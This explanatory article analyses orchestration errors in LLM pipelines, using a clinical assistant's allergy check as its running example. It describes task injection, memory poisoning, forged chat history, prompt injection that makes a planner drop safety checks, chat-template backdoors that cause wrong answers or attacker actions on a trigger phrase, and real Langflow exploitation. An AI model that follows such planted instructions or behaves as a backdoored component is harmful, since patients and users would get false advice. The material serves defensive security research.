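# Orchestration errors in LLM pipelines: how control of the surrounding software changes a model's answers

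## What does the orchestrator do between a user and a language model?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a patient's record, query a drug database or remember last week's conversation, so developers surround it with software that does these things and passes on the results. The orchestrator is the part of this software that coordinates the work by planning tasks, fetching data, calling outside services and writing the text that the model receives. The pipeline is the whole chain from the user's question to the answer on the screen. Orchestration errors are manipulations or failures of the orchestrator's control logic, which is the set of rules, code and plans that decide which steps run, in what order and with which data. The term comes from security research on healthcare assistants, where a wrong answer can lead to a wrong prescription.

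A model's context is all the text it receives in one call, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, any records or search results, and earlier turns of the conversation. The context is the model's only source of information about this particular patient. *MAP* (2025), a paper on assistants that serve several users at once, calls an LLM "essentially a text transformer" and gives the usual reason for building more around it, which is that a complicated job has to be split into sub-tasks, each with its own instructions and data. An agent is a language model with a role and tools, and often a memory of earlier messages. A tool is any outside function or service that the pipeline can call, such as a record lookup. When there are several agents, the orchestrator also has to carry messages between them, keep the job moving and step in when an agent departs from its instructions.

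### The parts of a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, analyse an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application takes the question and shows the answer. A healthcare platform holds the patients' electronic records. External resources supply translation, medical knowledge and data analysis. The language model does the reasoning and returns guidance. The orchestrator sits between these four components. Its task planner decides what needs doing, its task executor calls tools to do it, and its data pipeline stores intermediate results. Nagaraja and Bahsi use a diagram of the assistant's components and data flows to reason about attacks, and report no attack on a running copy.

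The design derives from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots that *Conversational health agents* (Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. Its task planner runs on a language model. In one method, the planner asks the model to propose three sequences of tasks, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and then to choose one. The task executor translates the question if necessary, runs the chosen tasks and returns the results to the planner. If the planner needs more information, perhaps because one result has raised a further question, the two repeat the process until the planner has enough to answer.

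Some results are too long for the model to read or in a form it cannot use, such as hours of raw heart-rate data. These go into the store, which openCHA calls the Data Pipe. The store can range from a simple table in the computer's working memory to a full database, and developers decide for each task whether the result goes there or straight to the model. The store is a form of shared memory, meaning stored text or data that later steps, agents or sessions read back. UC Irvine's project page for openCHA also lists a component that turns results into prompts and another that writes the reply. Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 paper on the assistant, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, simplifies this by giving the prompt-writing to the executor and the reply to the planner.

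A language model can do two jobs in the same pipeline. It helps choose the steps, and in a later call it writes an answer from their results, so its earlier output affects the context it answers from.

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design on the same principle, Google's personal health agent for users of wearable devices. A central orchestrator splits up the user's question, assigns the pieces to three specialist agents (one for data analysis, one for medical knowledge, one for coaching) and merges their outputs into a single reply. The developers sorted consumer health questions into 26 sub-types and gave each a primary agent and, where needed, supporting agents. An earlier preprint, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), reproduces the routing rules, which are a prompt containing a series of steps in English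 and sample questions. A language model uses this prompt to pick the primary and supporting agents. Control logic can therefore be written instructions or a plan that a model has just produced, as well as program code.

This complexity can improve a model's results. Heydari and colleagues compared a Gemini model on its own with the same model inside their data science agent, which writes an analysis plan, turns it into code, and corrects the code when it fails. The agent scored 75.6% on an expert rubric for plan quality, compared with 53.7% for the model alone. On the first attempt, its code passed 75.5% of the unit tests, compared with 58.4% for the model alone. The gains came from the software around the model, which was not retrained. However, the developers were testing their own system, and the results cover one specialist agent, not the orchestrator above it.

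### A correct run

Suppose a clinician asks the assistant whether a patient with a chest infection can have amoxicillin. The patient's record lists an allergy to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the assistant should say no and suggest an alternative. The question does not mention the allergy, so the pipeline has to find it in the record. The web application passes the question to the orchestrator, and the task planner draws up eight steps.

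1. Identify the patient. The task executor takes the patient number from the chart that the clinician has open and confirms it with the healthcare platform. Every later request for records uses this number.
2. Fetch the allergies. The platform returns one entry: penicillin, facial swelling, 2019.
3. Fetch the kidney function. The kidneys clear amoxicillin from the body, so poor function can call for a lower dose. The latest result shows a moderate reduction.
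4. Look up the guideline. The knowledge base returns a passage that gives amoxicillin as the first choice for this infection and doxycycline for patients who are allergic to penicillin.
5. Assemble the context. The orchestrator writes a single text from its standing instructions, the clinician's question, the allergy entry, the kidney result and the guideline passage.
6. Call the model. The text goes to the model, in some systems through a gateway, which is a relay between an application and one or more model providers. The model returns a draft: avoid amoxicillin because of the penicillin allergy, and consider doxycycline.
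7. Check the output. A fixed rule compares every drug that the draft recommends with the allergy list. Doxycycline passes.
8. Display the answer. The web application shows the draft to the clinician, with the allergy entry and the guideline as its sources.

The model writes the answer in step 6. If the planner runs on a model, as in openCHA, a model also helps choose the steps, but ordinary software does the rest. The model that writes the answer receives one line about an allergy, and only if steps 1, 2 and 5 all succeed. It never opens the record itself. Steps 2, 3 and 4 could run in any order, but the control logic must ensure that step 1 runs before the record lookups and step 7 before step 8.

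### What counts as an orchestration error

Nagaraja and Bahsi define orchestration errors as errors that arise when attackers manipulate the control logic that coordinates tasks, routes data or handles exchanges with the model. An attacker can redirect, alter or inject operations to influence the answer "even without direct access to the model itself". In the clinician's case, the attacker would interfere with the steps around the model without changing the model in step 6.

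The authors divide the attack into two stages. The attacker first compromises the workflow, by way of missing integrity checks, weak authentication or shared memory that nothing validates. The manipulation itself then takes one of four forms:

- task injection, which adds an unauthorised task to the workflow;
- task mismanagement, which sends tasks to the wrong agent or runs them in the wrong order;
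- memory poisoning, which plants malicious content in the orchestrator's intermediate memory;
- an agent-in-the-middle attack, which replaces or impersonates an outside tool or agent and feeds false data into the pipeline.

The last two change the data that passes between the steps and need not change any rule or plan. The orchestrator may then execute its instructions correctly, but on false data. So the category is somewhat wider than the phrase "control logic" suggests.

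The definition mostly describes deliberate attacks, but it lists "bugs, logic flaws, or adversarial manipulation" as possible causes of task mismanagement, so an ordinary malfunction counts as well. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) found such malfunctions in tests of smart-home orchestration that involved no attacker. Leaving the whole job to a language model worked for simple tasks but became unreliable when the order of steps mattered or several devices had to act together. The model-driven orchestrator omitted checks that should have come before an action, stopped too early and passed invalid values to devices. It also confused asking whether the air conditioner was on with turning it on. Although a smart home is very different from a clinic, omitting a check before an action is the same sort of fault as leaving step 2 out of a plan.

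The term itself is recent. The threat model that Nagaraja and Bahsi published in 2025 includes relevant attacks but has no category of that name. It examines the assistant component by component with STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In one of the threats it identifies, an attacker impersonates the task planner to send the model malicious prompts. In another, an attacker alters patient data in the data pipeline. The two are listed as separate threats to separate components. The threat model's diagram also places the planner, the executor and the data pipeline inside one security boundary, on the assumption that they trust each other. The method concentrates on data that crosses a boundary, which may partly explain why manipulation of the workflow as a whole did not yet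 stand out. Nagaraja and Bahsi also drew on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in LLM applications, but it had no entry about orchestration as such at the time.

The category of orchestration errors appeared once Nagaraja and Bahsi started from what an attacker wants. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) uses attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that lead to it. Orchestration errors are one of five branches under the goal of intervening in medical procedures. Its preprint dates from March 2026, as does *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, which reuses the tree and adds scores for how easy each path is to exploit and a comparison of defenses. Their university lists the goal-driven paper in the workshop proceedings of a 2025 security conference, so the term is probably a few months older than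 the preprints. Nagaraja and Bahsi wrote all three papers.

### Neighbouring attacks

One of the other four branches is interception of traffic between the user and the web application, a conventional attack that Nagaraja and Bahsi discuss only briefly. The remaining three are easier to confuse with orchestration errors, but they differ in what the attacker controls.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | In the clinician's case |
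|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Words in the model's input | The guideline passage contains a hidden instruction to disregard allergies, and the model follows it |
| Session mismanagement | A user's session, or what an earlier session left behind | The attacker takes over the clinician's session, or details from another patient's conversation carry over |
| Orchestration error | The control logic, or the data that passes between steps | The allergy lookup never runs |
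| Model tampering | The model's parameters, training data or files | A substitute model recommends penicillins whatever the context contains |

Prompt injection means placing text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction. The attacker may type it directly or hide it in a document or tool reply that the pipeline later fetches. A session is one continuing exchange between a user and the model, along with the context the orchestrator keeps for it. An attacker can hijack a session by stealing the token that identifies the user, or by planting a known session identifier and waiting for the user to work under it. Model tampering includes poisoning training data, swapping the model, and stealing a model's parameters, although theft alone doesn't change any answers.

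These distinctions are less clear in practice, mainly because a planner that runs on a language model also reads text. Suppose the guideline lookup runs before the allergy lookup and returns a passage containing an instruction to skip any further record checks. In a design like openCHA's, the result goes back to the planner, which decides what to do next. If the planner drops the allergy lookup, the attacker has taken over part of the control logic, and the prompt injection has caused an orchestration error. If the passage only sways the model's draft in step 6 and all eight steps run as planned, it is prompt injection without an orchestration error.

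Nagaraja and Bahsi's categories also overlap. They put a poisoned knowledge base under prompt injection and poisoned memory under orchestration errors, yet for both they cite the same study, of an attack called AgentPoison. A compromised plugin can belong to either branch, depending on whether it delivers hidden instructions or false data. Weak authentication can expose both user sessions and the orchestrator, and they represent it in both places with the same entry from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They also reuse one entry for missing integrity checks, which can let an attacker forge a task for the orchestrator or replace the model's files, so one weakness may enable attacks in two branches of the tree.

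## How can the answer change when the model itself has not been touched?

A model M takes a context c and returns text y = M(c). Code in the orchestrator, A, assembles c from its standing instructions, the user's question, patient records, tool results and memory. Later code, D, turns y into what the user sees or into an action, such as an order for a blood test. The result is therefore D(M(A(inputs))).

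Most models choose each word partly at random, so the same context can produce different answers, but the probabilities of those answers change only if the model, its settings or the context changes. An attacker who leaves the model alone can therefore interfere at three points. Before the call, they can alter the inputs or the assembly code, which changes c. During the call, they can send the request to a different model or change settings such as the maximum reply length. After the call, they can change D, and the user may then see something the model never wrote.

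### One change at a time

In the correct run, the assistant advised against amoxicillin because of the patient's penicillin allergy and suggested doxycycline. Each of the six alterations below changes one thing in that run.

If the allergy lookup returns nothing, the context contains only the question, a kidney result and a guideline that puts amoxicillin first. The model therefore recommends amoxicillin, which the guideline supports for a patient with no known allergy. A cautious model might tell the clinician to ask about allergies, but this is less likely if the orchestrator has filled the gap with "no known allergies". The fixed rule that compares recommended drugs with the allergy list will stop the draft if the orchestrator fetched the allergy but left it out of the context. If the lookup failed, however, the list is empty and amoxicillin passes.

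If the orchestrator uses the wrong patient number, the model receives a complete and consistent record of another patient, who has healthy kidneys and no allergies. It recommends amoxicillin, which would be suitable for that person. The fixed rule passes the draft because it checks it against the same wrong record. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this cross-patient context contamination, and suggest that a misdirected memory pointer or an agent that keeps state from the previous patient could cause it. The model might detect the error if the record contradicted the question, for instance if the clinician mentioned a retired patient and the record described a child.

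The effect of an old kidney value depends on the case. Here it makes no difference, because the allergy already rules out amoxicillin and the usual dose of doxycycline does not depend on kidney function. But it would matter if the patient had no allergy and had lost most of their kidney function since a normal test two years ago. If the orchestrator then supplied the old result as the latest one, the model would recommend the standard dose of amoxicillin, which would be right only if that result were still accurate. The value is genuine and belongs to the right patient, so checking only those two things would not catch the error.

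Reordering the sources doesn't change the facts in them, but it can still change the answer for a good reason if position carries meaning. For example, if the instructions state that the latest kidney result comes first and the entries have no dates, swapping that result with an older one makes the older value look current. Position may also affect how much weight a model gives to a passage, which researchers have tested on clinical questions.

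The orchestrator can also send the correct context to a different model instead of the original. A smaller or older model may miss that amoxicillin is a penicillin and recommend it because it is the guideline's first choice. That answer is reasonable only given the model's limited ability, since the context contained everything needed for a better one. Replacing the original model's files would be model tampering, but here both models are intact and only the destination of the request has changed.

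In the last alteration, the model receives the correct context and returns the correct answer, but the software then changes "avoid amoxicillin" to "amoxicillin is suitable". The fixed rule can catch this change if it runs afterwards, but if the change happens between the rule and the screen, no later step compares the text with the model's draft. A gateway outside the orchestrator can have the same effect if it rewrites responses.

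### Why the model usually cannot tell

A model has no memory of earlier calls unless the caller supplies it. If it remembered the patient from last week, it might detect some of these changes. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation history with every request. According to the guide, developers can write the earlier replies in that history themselves. OpenAI's documentation likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless." An orchestrator can therefore insert a reply in which the model appears to have approved amoxicillin yesterday, and the model has no record of its own to compare it with.

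Anthropic and OpenAI can also keep the conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version is in beta, and the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default and can keep whole conversations for longer. Server storage makes earlier turns harder to alter because the caller no longer resends them, but a caller can still start a new conversation with a false history. The model still receives the stored turns as input with each request rather than remembering them, and OpenAI bills for them each time.

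Callers can forge a model's earlier replies through Anthropic's interface. With models up to the Claude 4.5 generation, they could also write the opening words of the current reply, which the model then continued. The interface rejects such requests for later models.

The model also receives all its sources as one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. Control tokens mark the role of each passage, such as developer instructions, user message or tool result. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models distinguish these roles. They put the same passages of web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening.

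The probe gave an average probability of 85% that the passages in which the model had reasoned about its reply were the model's reasoning. The average was 83% after the researchers removed the markers, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's words. The style of the text had more influence than its label. This example used one model, but Ye and colleagues found similar confusion in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

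Models that respected labels more reliably would be safer against instructions that an outsider hides in a web page, but not against a compromised orchestrator, because the orchestrator assigns the labels. It can insert a false allergy result in the usual place, with the correct marker and in the usual style.

The markers do not prove origin, even when the orchestrator is trustworthy. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) traces the problem to the encoder, the function that turns text into tokens. Standard software uses the same encoder for trusted markers and untrusted messages, so a message that spells out a marker can be encoded as that marker. An outsider cannot forge a marker as long as no text they might submit produces a control token. The paper therefore proposes encoding messages with a separate encoder that cannot produce control tokens. This proposal assumes that an attacker does not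 control the code that writes the markers.

A model with tools could repeat the allergy list lookup if something looked wrong, but the second result may also be false because the orchestrator runs the lookup and passes on the result.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A chat template is a program that turns a list of messages into the single sequence a model expects, adding role markers and putting everything in order. It runs at every call. Most templates use Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, so they can do more than format text. Companies that host their own models apply the template on their servers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the template often comes in the same file as the parameters, as it does in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Volunteers and other third parties produce many of these files, so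 the last person to edit the template may have no connection with the model's developer.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the template in such files and left the parameters unchanged. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from the messages m. The altered template T′ looks for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message:

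- if the phrase is present, T′(m) is a hidden instruction followed by T(m);
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the change. In the formula, c has changed and M has not, although both came from the same file. This kind of attack counts as model tampering if we classify it by the file it alters, but it works like an orchestration error.

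The main experiment covered eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger, and with 500 questions per condition. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger. Accuracy differed from that baseline by an average of 1.7 percentage points when only the template was altered or only the trigger was present, but it fell to 15% with both. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a medical doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

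Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the models with four different programs for running them, and the results varied by less than 5% on average. They also gave three models tools and tested them as agents on AgentDojo, a set of banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. With the trigger, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's action in 69% of trials, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attempts on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task or ran out of space before it finished, so its lower figure does not show that it recognised the attack.

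Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *BadTemplate*. Their template always adds the hidden instruction, which tells the model to check for the trigger and assign a chosen category to any text that contains it. They tested six open models on five classification tasks, including film reviews, spam and news. With a single trigger word, Llama-3.1-70B chose the attacker's category for nearly all the film reviews, text messages and news items, but for only 36% of product reviews. Mistral-Small did so for 17% of product reviews, which is no better than chance with six categories. Because the instruction is always present, it can also affect inputs without the trigger. Accuracy on these mostly held up, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at detecting spam fell from 77% to 52%.

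Success rates were higher, between 91% and 100% on every task, for three models that Wang and colleagues class as closed. They could not edit these models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The result therefore shows how the models respond to an instruction placed there, but not that an outsider could change the template on a provider's server.

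There is little evidence that anyone is using this attack against real users. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, surveyed about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk and found no malicious templates. He called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". His method left about 50 templates to inspect, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, so the filtering may have missed some malicious ones. *Canary*, an unsigned project page, reports four templates with hidden behavioural instructions among 185,000 models. The one it quotes comes from a model with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded their own altered models to Hugging Face, the largest platform for open models, its security scans for threats such as malware and unsafe code raised no warning.

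### What an attacker still needs to know

Nagaraja and Bahsi define orchestration errors to include attacks made without direct access to the model. This is accurate if access means the ability to change the model's parameters, since none of the alterations above require it. The alterations differ in how much the attacker must know about the model's behaviour.

| Change | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know about the model |
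|---|---|---|
| Allergy omitted, record swapped or old value supplied | A lookup, or the data it returns | Very little, since a competent model relies on the record |
| Sources reordered | The code that assembles the context | Whether position affects this model's answer |
| Request sent to another model | The choice of model | That the substitute performs worse on this question |
| Hidden instruction in the template | The template file | Whether the model will follow the instruction |
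| Answer rewritten | Any code between the model and the screen | Nothing |

Hidden instructions depend most on the model, as the range from 17% to 100% in Wang and colleagues' results suggests. Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit, though their study does not show that one causes the other. An attacker can download the same open-weight model and test in advance whether hidden instructions work on it. For a hosted model, an ordinary paid account may be enough.

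The template attack is also the only one in the table that requires no access to the hospital's systems, provided the hospital downloads the altered file and a user happens to write the trigger phrase. The others require access to the pipeline and some knowledge of how it works. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the knowledge needed for orchestration errors as high, because the attacker has to understand how tasks pass between agents and how clinicians order tests, interpret them and prescribe, but they judge that prompt injection needs no clinical knowledge.

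An attacker who fully controls the orchestrator can use its permission to call the model. Without access to the model's parameters, the attacker can still submit any context, read the reply and try again until the model gives the desired answer.

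## How do attackers get hold of the control logic?

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree, any one of the three weaknesses is enough to let an attacker compromise the workflow. All three are familiar from ordinary software security and would exist even if the pipeline contained no language model.

One weakness that attackers can exploit is a lack of integrity checks on control flows and intermediate results. The orchestrator acts on a plan or an earlier step's result without verifying that a developer stored that plan or that the step produced that result. Another is weak authentication, where an interface that starts or manages tasks accepts requests without properly checking who sent them. The last is unvalidated shared memory, where later steps use the contents regardless of who wrote them.

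How useful a weakness is depends on where the attacker starts. In the clinician's assistant, it might work out as follows.

| Weakness | Outsider | Insider | Compromised supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integrity checks | Can submit a forged plan, but only if some interface they can reach accepts plans | Can edit a stored plan or a saved kidney result, and later steps will use it | Can alter a result on its way through the supplier's service |
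| Weak authentication | Can give the orchestrator orders as if they worked at the hospital | Can run or change workflows that belong to another department | Can use an account meant for one tool to start other tasks |
| Unvalidated shared memory | Can plant text through an ordinary chat, if the pipeline saves it | Can overwrite notes about patients they do not treat | Can have false tool output saved and reused in later sessions |

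Weak authentication helps outsiders most, because it lets them make calls that the system accepts. It matters less to a compromised supplier, because the pipeline already calls the supplier's tool and waits for the reply. Stronger authentication would not stop a correctly authenticated tool from returning false data.

### Langflow and the caller's own workflow

Langflow is an open-source program for building LLM pipelines and agents. Developers drag components onto a canvas and connect them, and each component can contain Python code. Langflow calls the finished diagram a flow and stores it in a database. The flow is the pipeline's control logic, so anyone who can choose which flow runs controls the orchestrator.

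Developers using Langflow can make a flow public, for example to offer a chatbot that visitors can use without an account. *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a record in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces Langflow's advisory about a flaw in the interface that builds these public flows. If a request included an optional flow definition, the server used it instead of the one in its database and ran any Python code it contained without isolating that code from the rest of the server. The code ran while Langflow was building the flow, before the flow started.

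The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33017. To exploit it, an attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which often appears in shared links. On servers that kept Langflow's default automatic login, an attacker didn't need an existing flow's identifier, because anyone could request an administrator's token and create a public flow.

Aviral Srivastava, the security researcher who found the flaw, reported it on 26 February 2026. He told The Hacker News, in *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), that Langflow could not fix it by requiring a login, because public flows are meant to accept anonymous callers. He recommended that the interface stop accepting flow definitions from callers. The advisory classifies the flaw as missing authentication and code injection, but it is a better example of a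 missing integrity check, because the server had the developer's flow and ran the caller's instead.

Langflow published the advisory on 17 March 2026. The security company Sysdig set up decoys, deliberately vulnerable servers that attract and record attackers, and its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) puts the first attempt about 20 hours later. Sysdig says no exploit code was public at that point and the attackers worked from the advisory's description. However, OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified eleven minutes after publication, includes a complete working example, so the attackers may have had little left to work out.

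Over 48 hours, the decoys recorded attempts from six internet addresses, which may represent only two attackers. Four addresses sent the same code within 35 minutes of each other, probably from one operator using a scanning tool. The code only tested whether the server was vulnerable. Of the remaining two, one listed directories, read the file of system accounts and tried to install a second program. The other copied the server's environment variables, where Langflow deployments usually keep database passwords and keys for paid AI services, then searched for databases and read files of secrets. Both sent data to the same server, which suggests that they also belonged to one operator.

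On 25 March, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this vulnerability to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Sources disagree about which versions are vulnerable. The advisory gives 1.8.1 as the last affected version, whereas NVD gives 1.8.2. The Hacker News reported a fix in the development build 1.9.0.dev8, but NVD counts builds up to dev11 as vulnerable. NVD gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report on another Langflow flaw, dates that version to 14 April. If that date is right, the fix came six days after the deadline, and agencies would have had to restrict access to the interface or stop using Langflow in the meantime.

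The flaw lets an outsider replace control logic, but only for the request that carries the replacement. Other visitors still get the stored flow. To change their answers, the attacker would have to use the code execution to alter the stored flow or something it relies on. This is feasible because the attacker's code runs with all the privileges of the Langflow server, and the advisory lists reading and writing files among the consequences.

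### Running another user's workflow

CVE-2026-55255 let anyone with a Langflow account run other users' flows, though not change them. Langflow has an interface that imitates OpenAI's, in which the caller specifies a flow, by name or by a long random identifier, where a model's name would normally go. Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, explains in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) that Langflow checked ownership when it looked up a flow by name, but not when it used the identifier. An attacker could therefore run someone else's flow on a question of their choice, using the owner's passwords and keys.

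An attacker cannot guess a flow's identifier, so exploiting the flaw requires another way to find it. On 25 June 2026, Sysdig watched an attacker request the list of flows from an exposed server and, 20 seconds later, submit identifiers from that list with a short prompt asking for API keys. This happened twice, and Clark does not report whether any keys came back. It was the first known attack to use the flaw, and it came six days after the advisory, as dated by GitLab (2026).

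The same operator had already tried CVE-2026-33017 on this server three days earlier, and tried it about four more times on 25 June. The aim was to download malicious software from the operator's own machine, but the download never succeeded. The script kept repeating the failed attempt, which was one of several signs that led Clark to conclude that it was running without close supervision.

Clark argues that the operator's priorities made sense. On a server with a single owner, anyone who can run code through the older flaw already controls every flow and password on it, so CVE-2026-55255 adds nothing. But on a hosting service that runs each customer's flows in a separate sandbox, the older flaw gives attackers control of their own sandbox, while the newer one lets them run another customer's flow without escaping it. The request also looks like normal use except for the identifier. If several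 clinics shared such a service, one customer could query another's assistant and perhaps obtain patient data, although this alone would not change the answers the other clinic received.

Exploiting this flaw requires an account, so it is mainly useful to insiders. Where automatic login is on, though, an outsider can get an account by requesting one, and the operator in June checked for that setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) originally listed 1.9.2 as the fixed version and later corrected this to 1.9.1. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 7 July and set a deadline of 10 July, allowing three days where it had allowed two weeks in March.

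### Earlier and later Langflow flaws

Both flaws followed an older one, CVE-2025-3248, that attackers still use. It was in the Langflow feature that checks whether a developer's custom Python code is valid. Anyone who could reach the feature could submit code, and the server would run it. Langflow fixed the flaw by requiring a login. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) lists 1.3.0 as the first safe version.

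CVE-2026-0768 is in the same feature. Researchers at Trend Research reported it in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerabilities on to vendors. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made it public on 9 January 2026 and describes it as a way to run code without logging in. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) lists version 1.4.2 as affected, which is later than the version that introduced the login requirement. Automatic login might explain why the requirement did not help, since it makes the server log everyone in.

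Attackers took much longer to use this flaw. VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of vulnerabilities, first saw attacks on its decoys on 29 August. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon, quoted in Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*, counted more than 50 detections that morning and knew of no public exploit code. According to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*, the attackers were after credentials for cloud and AI services.

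| Flaw | What it let a caller do | Versions affected | Made public | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code through the code checker | Before 1.3.0 | 7 April 2025 | By 12 April 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run code through the code checker | 1.4.2 listed | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Replace a public flow with their own | Before 1.9.0 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
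| CVE-2026-55255 | Run another user's flow | Before 1.9.1 | 19 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 |

The delays range from less than a day to more than seven months. The amount of detail in the advisories probably explains some of the difference. The advisories for CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-55255 both included sample requests, whereas Condon knew of no public example for CVE-2026-0768. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and earlier attacks may have missed the decoys that recorded these.

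Upgrading to 1.9.1 closed the flaws from March and June, but not the next one, CVE-2026-9198, which lets attackers bypass the login and run code. Field Effect, a security company, lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 4 August. In October, Ferris (2026) reported in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* that Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing and demonstrating attacks, had gained six Langflow modules. One covers CVE-2026-10134, which has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Ready-made modules help defenders test their servers, but they also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

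In Langflow versions before 1.7.1, CVE-2026-33497 let an attacker read any file that Langflow could open by sending a single anonymous request to the feature that serves profile pictures. One of these files holds the key that signs login tokens, which an attacker could use to forge a token and pose as a legitimate user. Upgrading prevents further theft, but a key that has already been stolen still works, so CrowdSec advises administrators to upgrade and then replace the key. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 addresses between 19 and 31 August.

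### Forged state in LangGraph

Langflow's flaws mostly concern who may call the orchestrator and which instructions it accepts. Two flaws in LangGraph, another open-source framework for agents, are closer to the third weakness, unvalidated memory. LangGraph can save an agent's state at intervals, in records called checkpoints, and reload it later. The agent relies on a checkpoint for its record of what has already happened, just as a model relies on its context.

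According to a summary in thenote.app's *7,000 Langflow servers are under attack*, an attacker can combine two LangGraph flaws to run code on the server. The first, CVE-2025-67644, is an injection flaw in the component that stores checkpoints in a small database, and it lets the attacker forge a record. The second, CVE-2026-28277, can make the server run the attacker's code when LangGraph turns the forged record back into working data. The summary also reports critical flaws in LangChain-core, a related library. It mentions public exploit code and available fixes for LangGraph, but no attacks at the time of writing. The page is a repost of someone else's article, so it is weaker evidence than the Langflow advisories.

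Code execution is the most serious result of a forged checkpoint, but an attacker could influence a clinical answer without it. They could insert a false entry into a well-formed record, such as a completed allergy check that never took place. The entry contains no code, so a fix that only prevented saved data from running as code would still let it through.

### What the intruders wanted

By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's researchers had counted twelve Langflow vulnerabilities with reported attacks, eleven of them added to the list that year. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) reports more than 15,000 successful attacks on the researchers' decoys through three of the twelve. The researchers also followed two intruders closely.

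One intruder broke in on 20 May through a flaw that let outsiders write files to the server. Over the next two weeks, this intruder installed remote-access software and set up a task that ran every hour. A program that collected passwords and keys ran for about 20 seconds on 30 May and sent its results to an outside address. The other intruder entered a different decoy through CVE-2025-3248 on 22 April, started mining cryptocurrency in late May, switched off the system's audit log on 10 June and began looking for other targets two weeks later.

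Both intruders had weeks to rewrite the flows on these servers, but Reiter and colleagues list no such change in their published timelines. They describe both attackers as financially motivated, and Clark reached the same conclusion about the operator in June. Other attackers wanted the servers' network connections. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (2026), by Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, describes attackers who used CVE-2025-3248 to recruit Langflow servers into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that floods other sites with traffic.

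None of these accounts describes an intruder who altered control logic to change a model's answers, or an attack on a healthcare assistant. The nearest case is the operator who ran another user's flow and asked it for API keys. That person wanted the keys for themselves and left the flow unchanged for its owner.

Some in the industry expect this to change. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SC Media that stolen credentials might let attackers poison pipelines and corrupt tool calls, which could do far more damage than the original break-ins. The incidents partly support his prediction, because the intruders obtained, or tried to obtain, the access such an attack would require.

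The attackers might have stopped there because they could sell or use keys for AI and cloud services immediately, whatever the server was for, and collect them from thousands of machines with a script. To change a clinical recommendation, an attacker needs knowledge of one particular workflow and a reason to harm or profit from the people who depend on it. An intruder who scans the whole internet for vulnerable servers is unlikely to have either.

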